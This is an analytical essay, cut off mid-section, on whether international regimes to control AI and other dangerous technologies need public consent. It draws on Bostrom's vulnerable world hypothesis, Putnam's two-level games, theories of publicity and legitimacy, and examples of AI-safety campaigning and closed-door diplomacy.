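# Global control of powerful technology and public consent: how such plans are received, and whether they can go ahead without the public

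## What plans for global technology control ask for, and what public buy-in means

A global control regime is a lasting arrangement by which several states jointly restrict or supervise a technology. States have built such regimes for nuclear material and chemical weapons, and researchers have recently drafted similar ones for artificial intelligence. Much of the writing on these regimes concerns whether states would join and whether inspectors could detect cheating. Another question is whether the publics of the member states have to accept the plan, and whether governments can go ahead if they don't.

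If two governments, each home to companies that train advanced AI systems, believed that training should stay below a certain size, they could set the limit in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind. A treaty body would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP upward, which is about what 16 H100s (a common AI chip) can do in a week, and existing models could receive no further training above 10^23 FLOP.

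The two governments now have to decide whom to tell and whom to ask. Data-centre owners will notice the inspectors, and legislators will have to fund them, but voters may hear nothing unless somebody tells them. Actual diplomacy is still far from this stage. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to an AI dialogue that will meet by November. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected incident notification at most.

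### From shared standards to inspections

How much acceptance a plan needs depends partly on what it takes away and from whom. Shared standards, which take away the least, involve states agreeing on a safety practice, such as a common rule for reporting laboratory accidents, and each applying it through its own agencies and courts.

Export limits go further, although much of the burden falls on foreigners, who cannot vote in the exporting country. One state can impose them alone, and so can a supplier club, an informal group of exporting states that agree to withhold certain goods or knowledge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that strong controls on chip exports and very tight security around trained models would let the United States keep its lead without an international agreement.

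A treaty with inspections is a bigger step, because a state opens its own sites to outsiders. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. No international body had held that much control by voluntary agreement before, and Finke attributes this to governments' strong belief in the danger of nuclear war. A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another's suspected site, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which relies on a 2021 source, no member had used this power.

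*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for controlling AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, six include challenge inspections, and four include switches that can shut chips down remotely. Two would monitor where AI researchers work. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, so it doesn't show how the public would react to these measures.

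It does find, though, that as the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls, the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably find a 10-megawatt facility, which holds roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The draft treaty's monitoring starts at 16 chips running for a week. Tracking chips from the factory closes part of that gap, since few firms can make them, but chips already in circulation could be in any ordinary building. To find them all, a state would have to watch its own citizens closely, and enforcing the treaty would start to involve domestic policing.

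### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the most far-reaching kind of plan, which would greatly expand policing within states and governance above them. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, and nobody can put a ball back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than any particular wisdom. An atomic bomb happens to need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have removed the ingredients from people's homes.

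The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the present one, and it has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing even the most abhorred crimes. No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

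Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear weapons from household materials | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain strong incentives to use destructive force | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the striker | Global governance |
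| 2b | Very many actors each do slight damage because it pays them | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, in some cases with policing |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated actors would run | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by the first actor, if reckless ones do not follow |

He then works by elimination. Stopping technological development altogether would require inventive activity to cease almost everywhere, which he counts as a catastrophe of its own. Slowing the dangerous technologies while speeding up the protective ones buys time, but it does not cure a vulnerability that lasts. Changing people's motives does little against Type 1. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, to within several powers of ten, how many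 willing destroyers a new technology would need. (A halving is 0.3 of a power of ten. Spread the uncertainty evenly over three to six powers of ten, and the halving removes 5 to 10 per cent of the cases.)

The two remaining capacities are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Such policing would let a state intercept any individual or small group preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates it with a camera-and-microphone tag that everybody wears. Strong global governance would reliably settle the gravest conflicts between states. Policing alone would not prevent a first strike, because the state itself is the danger, and a world body without domestic policing could not stop someone making a bomb at home. Bostrom argues that the two capacities together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, and that nothing else gives a *general* ability to do so.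 He adds that the warning before a Type 1 disaster could be as short as hours or days, so the necessary systems would have to exist beforehand.

The word "general" matters because controlling a single technology with a narrow supply chain requires less. Advanced AI chips are such a case for now. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company fabricates nearly all of them and one other makes the lithography machines. Bostrom accepts this point, and thinks it may be prudent to begin with partial measures such as higher biosecurity standards and background checks in certain laboratories. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

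He therefore offers one reason for the two capacities, which others can weigh against the reasons against them. He states that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides", and that readers should not take this silence to mean that the objections are weak. He later lists several, including despots who can no longer be overthrown and a world government that, once captured, leaves nowhere to try a better way.

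Bostrom's argument leaves open whether the public must consent. He expects the public to support drastic measures after spectacular warnings, such as the loss of a few cities, and accepts that without such warnings the will to act may never develop. He also says that the required capacity need not include the ability to work by "only fully legitimate means", so a dominant superpower that imposed its scheme on everyone else would satisfy the hypothesis. One could accept every step of the argument and still deny that anyone has the right to build such a system.

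### Opinion, consent, compliance, and the right to rule

"Public buy-in" can mean favourable opinion, which polls measure, or consent, given through an election or a legislature's vote. It can also mean willing compliance, where companies register their chips honestly and engineers do not move their work to a server in a non-member state.

A government may have public support, ratification or compliance without the other two. A treaty capping AI training could win 65 per cent support in polls and still fail in the US Senate, where it would need two-thirds of the votes. It could also pass the Senate, and half the laboratories could then quietly evade it. Compliance matters more as what inspectors look for gets smaller. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared rely partly on protected whistleblowers, so they need members of the public who think the rule is worth defending.

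Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution has justified legitimacy if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing disobedience. It has perceived legitimacy if people widely believe that it has that right. When people argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate, they are disagreeing about whether it has the right to rule, not about whether others believe it does. Buchanan and Keohane argue that perceived legitimacy also matters in practice, because in a democratic age multilateral institutions will thrive only if democratic publics view them as legitimate.

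Most people in both countries might trust an AI inspectorate whose annual reports are reassuring, even though its director leaves one favoured company's data centres off the inspection list and shreds the complaints. The inspectorate would have high perceived legitimacy but low justified legitimacy, at least on Buchanan and Keohane's standard, by which outsiders must be able to challenge an institution and help to revise its aims. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, such a body can be an effective, *de facto* authority without being a legitimate one.

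In the reverse case, the inspectorate visits every site, answers its critics and has the approval of both legislatures, but half the country believes a rumour that it works for a foreign army. It may have every right to rule, yet people may still refuse to let its inspectors in. Secrecy can sustain belief in an institution's right to rule for a while by shutting out outsiders, but in this account the right itself partly depends on them.

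### Four degrees of openness

Governments can be more or less open about such a plan. In an open process, the two governments announce their talks, publish what they propose and put the result to a public decision. In a closed-door negotiation, the existence and aim of the talks are public, but their content is not. A quiet arrangement is lawful, but the governments neither publicise it nor put it to a public decision. For example, each might tighten its chip licences under existing law without issuing a press release. In a covert plan, the governments deliberately hide the plan's existence or true purpose from the public or the legislature. The same licences would be covert if ministers presented them as a measure against smuggling when their purpose was to implement a cap agreed with a rival.

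A plan can keep some details confidential without being covert. The draft treaty, for example, would let the treaty body's staff see training data from monitored runs, subject to restrictions. A legislature could approve that rule publicly without anyone publishing the data.

### A deal that two audiences must accept

Negotiators may want to move down this scale because a deal they reach with each other can still fail at home. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international bargaining as a two-level game. Negotiators seek a tentative agreement with each other at Level I, and each takes it home for ratification at Level II. Putnam uses "ratification" broadly, for any domestic decision needed to endorse the deal or carry it out, and his examples cover all three forms of buy-in. The Senate may vote a treaty down. Public reaction may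 stop a deal, as when American and Iranian talks on trading arms for hostages collapsed once they became known. Or trade unions may refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has promised to the International Monetary Fund.

A win-set is the set of agreements that a home audience would accept. A deal can last only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. Larger win-sets make agreement more likely, although a negotiator with a small one can bargain harder by saying "I could never get this past my parliament". When a government signs in good faith and its home audience then rejects the deal, Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. Win-sets grow when people expect to suffer without an agreement. They often shrink when an issue becomes politicised, because that tends to bring in groups who mind less if the talks fail. Putnam gives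 this as one reason why most professional diplomats value secrecy.

Return to the two governments, and let them bargain over how many foreign inspections each country will receive in a year. Country A fears cheating and wants many. Country B fears espionage and wants few. The officials on both sides are more flexible than their publics. (Putnam starts with negotiators who have no preferences of their own and later drops that assumption; the example needs it dropped.)

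| | Country A | Country B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials would accept | 6 or more | 14 or fewer | 6 to 14 |
| The home audience would accept | 12 or more | 8 or fewer | None |

The governments cannot reach a deal if they need approval for it at home, but if they hide it, they can sign anything from 6 to 14, and they settle on 10.

But both sides still have to carry out the deal. B's data-centre owners must admit inspectors ten times a year, and A's legislature must fund the inspectors. Once the two publics learn of the arrangement, they in effect decide whether to ratify it, and ten visits are two too many for B's public and two too few for A's. No number of visits was acceptable to both publics before the signing, and secrecy did not change that. Their limits might move in the meantime. B's public could discover that ten visits did no harm, or could be so angry at the deception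 that it now refuses even eight. The example also applies only to lasting arrangements, since blocking a single shipment requires no continued cooperation.

The governments could instead change the deal. Suppose A adds chip sales that B's industry badly wants, and B's public will now tolerate 13 visits. Both publics would then accept 12 or 13, so the governments could sign openly. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. His main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany promised fiscal stimulus and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. A minority inside each government had already wanted its own side's concession, and the governments carried out nearly everything they had pledged. Even there, it helped that Chancellor Helmut Schmidt hid his support for the stimulus and acted reluctant in public to the end.

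There are four competing positions on what the two governments should do. Those who put public consent first want them to publish the plan and win approval before it binds anyone. Advocates of quiet agreement want officials to settle lawful measures among themselves, without publicity or a public vote. Those who defend secrecy where needed would hide a plan's existence or purpose if disclosure would defeat it. Opponents of any global control want the governments to reject all such plans, no matter how many people approve.

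## The case for winning public consent first

Those who put public consent first argue partly from principle and partly from what campaigners have learned by talking to legislators.

### Publicity and the right to rule

Immanuel Kant proposed the oldest of these principles, the publicity test, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat that principle. One of his examples is a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour lying between parts of its territory. The large state cannot announce its plan, because small states would unite against it and rival powers would compete for the territory.

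A cap on AI training that two governments openly defend as a safety measure passes the test, while chip licences disguised as a measure against smuggling fail it if revealing their real purpose would cause an outcry. The test allows some secrecy. A tax office can announce that it makes surprise audits without publishing the dates, and an AI inspectorate could do the same.

The test also does not require a vote. Kant saw that a policy can pass it and still be unjust, since an actor with overwhelming power can announce its plans and carry them out anyway. A superpower could pass the test, for example, while openly imposing a chip regime on everyone else.

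John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choosing the principles of their society must assume that everyone will know them and know that others accept them. That excludes rules that work only while people misunderstand them. Under this condition, officials could not exaggerate a danger to win support for a technology regime, even a good one, and data-centre owners would have to be able to comply while knowing what the inspectors were for. Rawls had the basic structure of a society in mind, so his condition doesn't apply directly to a treaty, but it is more relevant to a regime that lasts decades and sends police to look for hidden computers.

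Buchanan and Keohane's standard for international institutions is more demanding. Democratic states must consent to the institution and continue to consent. The institution must respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and keep to its own procedures and goals. It must also give outsiders enough information to check that it meets these conditions and to contest its goals. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to apply one set of rules to every company, publish findings that independent scientists could use, and let critics argue that the training cap is set at the wrong level. Parliaments would also need a way to withdraw consent. A secret annex fails the standard because parliaments cannot withdraw consent from a commitment they don't know about.

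However, the consent in question is that of democratic *states*. A legislature can give that consent by openly ratifying a cap most voters dislike, so these principles support openness more firmly than they support a popular vote.

### Whose values, and whose emergency

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, worry about the people who draw up such plans. Both worked at research centres on catastrophic risk, at Oxford and Cambridge. They criticise the outlook on which their field was founded, which combines the wish to move beyond human biology, the aim of maximising total well-being, and the belief that the far future matters most. Under Bostrom's early definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if they had died out in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that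 few people outside the field would agree.

The disagreement matters because people's values determine which risks seem worth taking. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in surpassing its biology sees delaying AI as a danger, while someone who doesn't sees it as a precaution. Cremer and Kemp object to giving a privileged say over everyone's future to one unrepresentative group, which is clustered around a few rich universities and San Francisco and disproportionately funded by the very wealthy. They do not claim that the field's values are false.

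Cremer and Kemp also fear what governments do when they believe the stakes are extreme. In what they call the "Stomp Reflex", governments use emergency powers to reassert authority, and the temporary powers stay in place. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions became the basis for a vast surveillance network. Because of the threat of nuclear war, the US president alone can order a launch. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where executives used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the size and severity of the disaster. They think Bostrom's preventive policing would encourage the same reflex, and note that the armies, technology firms and powerful states that would run the surveillance are often the ones building the dangerous technology.

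This evidence is uneven. Governments may invoke more powers in disasters that are worse in ways the statistical controls don't capture. Congress voted for the Patriot Act, so that case shows the danger of hasty consent. Requiring the legislature's approval first would not have prevented it.

Cremer and Kemp think scholars dismiss bans and moratoriums on technology too quickly. They point to the 1976 convention against weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research. But they want deliberative assemblies, where ordinary citizens hear evidence and debate, to consider proposals first, and a wider group of citizens to approve them before they go ahead.

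One reason Cremer and Kemp give is that diverse groups judge better. They rely on a model by Hong and Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers beats a more uniform group whose members are individually more accurate. But the solvers in that model all want the same thing, while Cremer and Kemp themselves complain that people want different futures. Their other argument relies on fewer assumptions. Voters who would die in a catastrophe have a reason to veto schemes that risk one, and they only have to recognise the threat to do so.

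### What the campaigners have tried

People can consent to a plan only if somebody has described it to them. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, complained in 2023 that those most worried about AI were avoiding this. Many privately believed that progress towards AI as capable as people should stop, but they judged a stop infeasible and so argued in public for something milder, such as "responsible scaling policies", under which companies add safeguards as their models grow more capable. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably leaves listeners with a false belief. It also makes it harder for everyone else to be candid. Because so few people said openly that they wanted a stop, others kept telling Leahy and Alfour that theirs was a minority view.

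Readers disputed the word "lying". One pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, so long as he doesn't hide his preference for $20. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ agreed that the silence makes it harder for others to be honest, but rejected the charges of lying and cowardice. OliviaJ had become more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington. Whether or not the silence counts as lying, legislators who pass a modest rule have not approved a halt, even if the rule's backers privately regard it as a step towards one.

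Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, explains that staff at the campaign group ControlAI email British legislators cold, brief them fully on the risk of extinction and ask for their public support. Experts had warned him that politicians would not be receptive. In his experience, persuading them is the easiest step, because most have never been told about the risk.

lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that 125 legislators had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026, sixteen months after the group made its first approaches. About three staff had held more than 160 meetings, and just under half of the politicians who arrived uncommitted signed. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary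 motion and ended in a Climate Change Act. lgonza and a co-author declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI.

A commenter on Alfour's post objected that only 35 of the 112 supporters at that point sat in the 650-member House of Commons. He searched for what five of them had said about AI and found one speech on the dangers of superintelligence. Another commenter thought that information might be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that passing a law that cost companies a lot of money would take persuasion. Alfour pointed to two debates in the House of Lords and insisted that the experts had at least been wrong about what politicians would listen to.

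That narrower claim seems right. But in the statement they signed, legislators said that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asked Britain to introduce the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful systems. The statement mentions no ban, treaty or inspectors, so signing it does not amount to consent to a global control regime. The wider public also played only a small part. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures.

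Other campaigners address the public directly and ask for a pause. They argue that critics now have to prove that advanced AI is dangerous, and that a pause would make companies prove it is safe. They prefer a short, simple demand because voters can hold a politician to it. They also think that safety researchers who work inside AI companies confuse people, since few would expect someone to help build something he believes could kill everyone. They concede that a single divisive politician could adopt the slogan and make it partisan.

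A drawback of bringing the public in is that people asked to approve one plan may approve a different one. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that safety advocates may have to give up some control of their story, because a sense of unfairness and demoralisation is driving many people to act.

The demand for global control became explicit in September 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in Britain and promote an international prohibition. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an agreement, and that the government answered that this was not the right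 approach. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced similar bills in Congress, where both went to committee. Legislators in both countries now have a published text to accept or refuse, as the consent-first position asks, but neither legislature has accepted one.

RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) presents the bills as the work of ControlAI, a donor-funded group in London. The article overstates the group's role. It repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted the American bill, but also quotes *Time*, which reported only that the group "consulted" on it. Still, the complaint resembles Cremer and Kemp's about small, well-funded circles. A campaign can best answer it by winning votes from people who have no obligation to the campaign.

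### Consent to build, or consent to ban?

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and more than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* appeared. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

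Both conditions apply to lifting the ban, not to imposing it. A government that banned superintelligence by decree, against its voters' wishes, would have done what the signatories ask. The text also does not specify who should impose the ban or what would count as strong buy-in, which could be 60 per cent in a poll, a referendum, or a vote in every legislature.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense". His description fits the condition about scientists, but the condition about the public goes further, because people could refuse a superintelligence that every expert judged safe. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, says that AI developers have not been "asking humanity if this is OK", and that the institute did ask. In its poll of Americans, 64 per cent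 wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe.

One signatory argues in *The Perpetual Technological Cage* that building superintelligence should need public approval even if banning it doesn't, because without a global consensus everybody will share the risks but not the gains. People are normally entitled to refuse a danger that others would impose on them for profit, and regulators keep untested drugs off the market without holding a referendum. A legislature can also repeal a ban, but voters could not reverse a decision to build superintelligence once it had escaped human control.

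It is only partly true that development goes ahead without a vote. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that the elected Trump administration has ruled out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models. Americans can vote that policy out, but people in Kenya or Chile, who would also die in any extinction, cannot. Publicity alone has not protected them. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* observes that the heads of AI companies have themselves warned of extinction, yet their companies have continued. This fits Kant's point that the powerful have no need to hide their plans.

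But somebody has to enforce a ban. Casar's bill would halt the training of systems above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. People who recklessly breached certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. A global version would add foreign inspectors and a search for hidden chips. If AI would have cured some diseases, repealing the ban later would not help people who had already died of them. A rule that needs no public approval to impose but "strong" approval to remove is also somewhat lopsided. A 55 per cent majority in favour of going ahead might not be enough to lift it.

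So consent seems owed for both, in different forms. A short halt that binds a few companies, enacted by ordinary statute with an expiry date, burdens the public no more than other safety laws do. A lasting regime with search powers needs open ratification and a way out. Building a system whose makers think it could kill everyone would seem to need the agreement of people in every country, and no procedure exists for obtaining it.

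### Who could give consent, and how well

Any plan that claims humanity's approval faces the problem that there is no worldwide electorate. Buchanan and Keohane avoid this problem by asking for the consent of democratic states, together with openness to outside critics. Citizens' meetings can supplement that consent. In 2009 the Danish Board of Technology, which ran public consultations on science, organised World Wide Views on Global Warming, in which about 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed the same questions before the Copenhagen climate summit. The participants had no power to authorise anything, but the exercise showed that organisers can put one global question to ordinary people in very different countries.

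Critics say that the public knows too little about AI or treaties to judge them. Cremer and Kemp reply that experts usually complain instead that citizens are too cautious, as with genetically modified crops and nuclear power. When people study an issue together, they often become more concerned and more willing to act, and climate assemblies have recommended sweeping changes. At Denmark's first consensus conference, in 1987, a small lay panel questioned experts on gene technology and then wrote a report. The panel opposed public funding for the genetic modification of animals, and parliament left such work out of its first biotechnology research programme.

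Lay people can evidently learn enough to give usable advice. But an assembly is only a handful of people who have spent days on the subject, and voters who haven't studied it won't necessarily approve of a rule they have to live with just because the assembly did. If the public is as cautious as Cremer and Kemp say, superintelligence might also never win strong support, however safe it became.

Winning consent is also slow. ControlAI took about 21 months to get from its first cold emails to a bill, which the government opposes. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* questions whether intermittent public pressure is durable enough, since American, British and European authorities have delayed or weakened rules that large majorities want. People who prefer to work through officials take this as a reason to do so. Defenders of consent reply that hasty measures are the ones they fear,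 and that a legislature can pass a narrow, temporary halt quickly and deliberate on the permanent regime afterwards. That is sensible, but the temporary halt would then come before the wider public's consent.

Authoritarian states pose the hardest problem, because any serious agreement on AI would have to include China. China has no free elections, so requiring its citizens' consent would block an agreement that might protect everyone, but going ahead without it would place more than a billion people under a regime they never chose. Buchanan and Keohane count only the consent of democracies, because an authoritarian government cannot consent on its people's behalf, and they rely on human rights and openness to protect everyone else. Those conditions restrain the international body much more than they restrain a government that searches its own citizens' homes for hidden chips and may welcome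 a pretext to do so. If the treaty is public, those citizens can at least find out which searches it requires and which ones their government has added.

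## The case for quiet agreement among governments

Governments make most of their agreements with one another without asking voters. Those who favour quiet agreement think officials could build a control regime for a dangerous technology in the same way and let the public judge it by its results. On this view, the public can consent afterwards, and its consent may be better informed because people who have lived under a licensing rule for five years know more about it than people reading a draft. Voters who dislike the results can remove the government, but this check works only if they can tell what the results are and who produced them.

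### Advising officials in private

A co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open appeal for international limits on AI. But he estimates that 70 per cent of the centre's work is invisible, consisting of memos and letters each written for one policymaker. He guesses that perhaps 90 per cent of policy work inside administrations is also invisible.

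The co-founder's preference for this work depends on where power lies. In Britain the prime minister comes from Parliament, so a group that briefs enough MPs can hope to make the government act. In France voters directly elect the president, who appoints the prime minister, and the main AI law comes from the European Union. The co-founder thinks two or three people in the French executive matter more for AI policy than the whole parliament, and that briefing them takes less time than winning over parliament. He applies the same reasoning to international bodies, since the G7 and the OECD have no parliament that could overrule the officials who meet there. Even where a legislature has acted, as with the EU's AI Act, somebody in the executive must be willing to impose the fines. The Act also does not cover military uses.

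People new to advising policymakers often deliver a prepared warning because they assume they will get only one meeting. A bad meeting matters little when there are hundreds of MPs to visit, but when the relevant officials are three or four people who all know each other, the adviser may lose access to all of them. One recommended approach is to ask what the official is working on that month and send a short note about it, perhaps on a subject far from catastrophic risk. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the adviser's main concern, and by then trusts the answer. CeSIA worked this way on the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which AI companies answer a published list of questions about their practices. While helping with the list, it got two questions included, one on whistleblower protection and one on the level at which a system's risks become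 unreasonable.

Those are modest gains, and outsiders can rarely tell who caused them. The co-founder says that CeSIA was not present when governments made most of their larger decisions on AI, and that public pressure may have helped insiders gain access to policymakers.

A critic who works in the same French circles thinks the larger problem is that mistakes in hidden work go uncorrected. A clumsy public campaign attracts criticism and loses its reputation, but a clumsy private memo to one of three officials may close that office to everybody without anyone else knowing why. Advisers who depend on being welcome also have a reason to avoid raising unwelcome subjects. The critic wants inside work to continue, but wants advisers to lay out their reasoning, so that trust depends on their being right rather than on their giving officials political cover.

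Access also ends when the government that granted it leaves office. A new president replaces the advisers, and several years of notes and introductions are lost. Parliamentary and public support takes longer to build, but it is harder for one hostile administration to remove. The co-founder accepts this, and that much of his centre's strategy will have to wait if the United States refuses to engage until 2028.

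Another objection concerns what insiders can ask for. CeSIA partly measures its success by how often official documents adopt its recommendations. Alfour of ControlAI answers that officials mostly adopt language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show how far the advisers have adapted to the officials. This seems to me the most damaging objection for a strict regime, because a limit on training would have to go well beyond what officials now consider reasonable. Working through insiders is better suited to reporting duties and whistleblower rules.

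Quiet agreement still makes some use of public opinion. CeSIA has a poll by the firm OpinionWay in which French respondents favored red lines by nine to one. CeSIA finds the poll useful because an adviser can show it to an official as evidence that a measure carries no political risk.

### Why negotiators close the door

Putnam's diplomats valued secrecy because publicity brings in people who mind less if the talks fail. Economists and political scientists have added a second reason, the negotiators' own reputations. David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) models the drawbacks of letting the public watch international bargaining. A negotiator has an incentive to posture when his voters are watching, because refusing to compromise shows them whose side he is on.

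Negotiating in public can prevent a deal that both sides want, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each country. If both negotiators are flexible, they have an 80 per cent chance of reaching it, so the talks are worth 8 to each side. If one holds out, the chance falls to 60 per cent, and if both do, to 30. In private, neither gains by holding out. But suppose voters are watching, and a reputation for toughness is worth 4 to each negotiator. Holding out then gives a negotiator 10 (6 plus 4) instead of 8 if the other side is flexible, and 7 (3 plus 4) instead of 6 if the other side holds out too. So both hold out, and the chance of agreement drops from 80 per cent to 30.

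*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* reaches a similar result by assuming that employers are unsure of their negotiators' skill rather than their loyalty. In the paper, some negotiators read the other side better than others, and employers do not know which kind they have hired. When employers can watch, the less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look skilled.

Meeting in private may also improve the discussion itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) cites James Madison, who thought that secrecy let delegates to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 change their minds, because they would have felt bound to defend positions they had first stated in public. The political theorist Simone Chambers (2004) grants that an audience makes speakers offer reasons other people could share, but warns that it also draws them towards "plebiscitary"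 reasons, which are shallow or manipulative and aim to please the crowd. An official who privately thinks a training cap is set ten times too high might say so to a counterpart, but would be more likely to appeal to national greatness at a televised session.

The opposing theory is that an audience civilises politics, because people don't want to seem selfish in public. Daniel Naurin tested it on business lobbyists, who could be expected to have the most self-interest to hide. For *Deliberation behind closed doors* (2007), he interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about set scenarios and compared their answers with a sample of previously confidential lobbying letters. He concluded that the civilising effect was overrated. Lobbyists already appealed to the public interest in private, because officials expected them to. In *Backstage behaviour?* (2007), he found that the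 comparison supported the negotiation theorists, who warn that openness can harm problem-solving and sharpen divisions. But lobbyists trying to persuade an official are not trading concessions as states do, so his results are more relevant to the quality of argument than to the chance of a treaty.

Evidence on how governments negotiate comes from the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet. Over the decades, the Council opened its formal sessions to more public scrutiny. *Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) studied its negotiations from 1990 to 2019 and found that ministers came to make much more use of breaks in which nobody took minutes, especially lunch, often to discuss controversial subjects. Breaks became more common where transparency had increased and where ministers feared Eurosceptic opposition at home. *How lunch breaks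 reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) adds that these conversations make agreement easier. If a parliament insisted on open AI talks, negotiators might therefore move more of their discussion into unrecorded breaks. *Analysing the trade-off between transparency and efficiency in the Council* (Novak and Hillebrandt), which used the Council's replies to requests for documents along with interviews, found a less simple trade-off, in which openness affected the Council's efficiency in several ways, some of them not harmful.

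Privacy can also help negotiators make deals that harm people outside the negotiations. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines disputes at the World Trade Organization, whose rules send the parties into private consultations first. States settle more readily in private, but they can also make deals at the expense of other countries. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman found that people who had to compete for a place in a deal used private channels to seek favours from whoever was in charge. When all communication was public, the players divided the money more equally. Chip controls affect many outsiders, including every country that buys chips but makes none.

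Almost all of this research defends secrecy only during the talks. In the model of aggressive negotiators, the negotiators' employers still see the final deal. The philosopher Jon Elster, writing about constitutions, wanted secret committees followed by a public assembly, so that people could discuss seriously and any bargain would still have to face public scrutiny. The evidence therefore supports closed-door negotiation well, but it gives much less support to a quiet arrangement, in which the public never sees the result either.

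### The end of Europe's permissive consensus

From the 1950s, European governments pooled control over coal, farming and trade with little public debate, even about the results, and most voters took little notice. Political scientists call this a permissive consensus. According to openDemocracy, elites almost never asked for explicit approval but could count on a basic level of unexpressed support.

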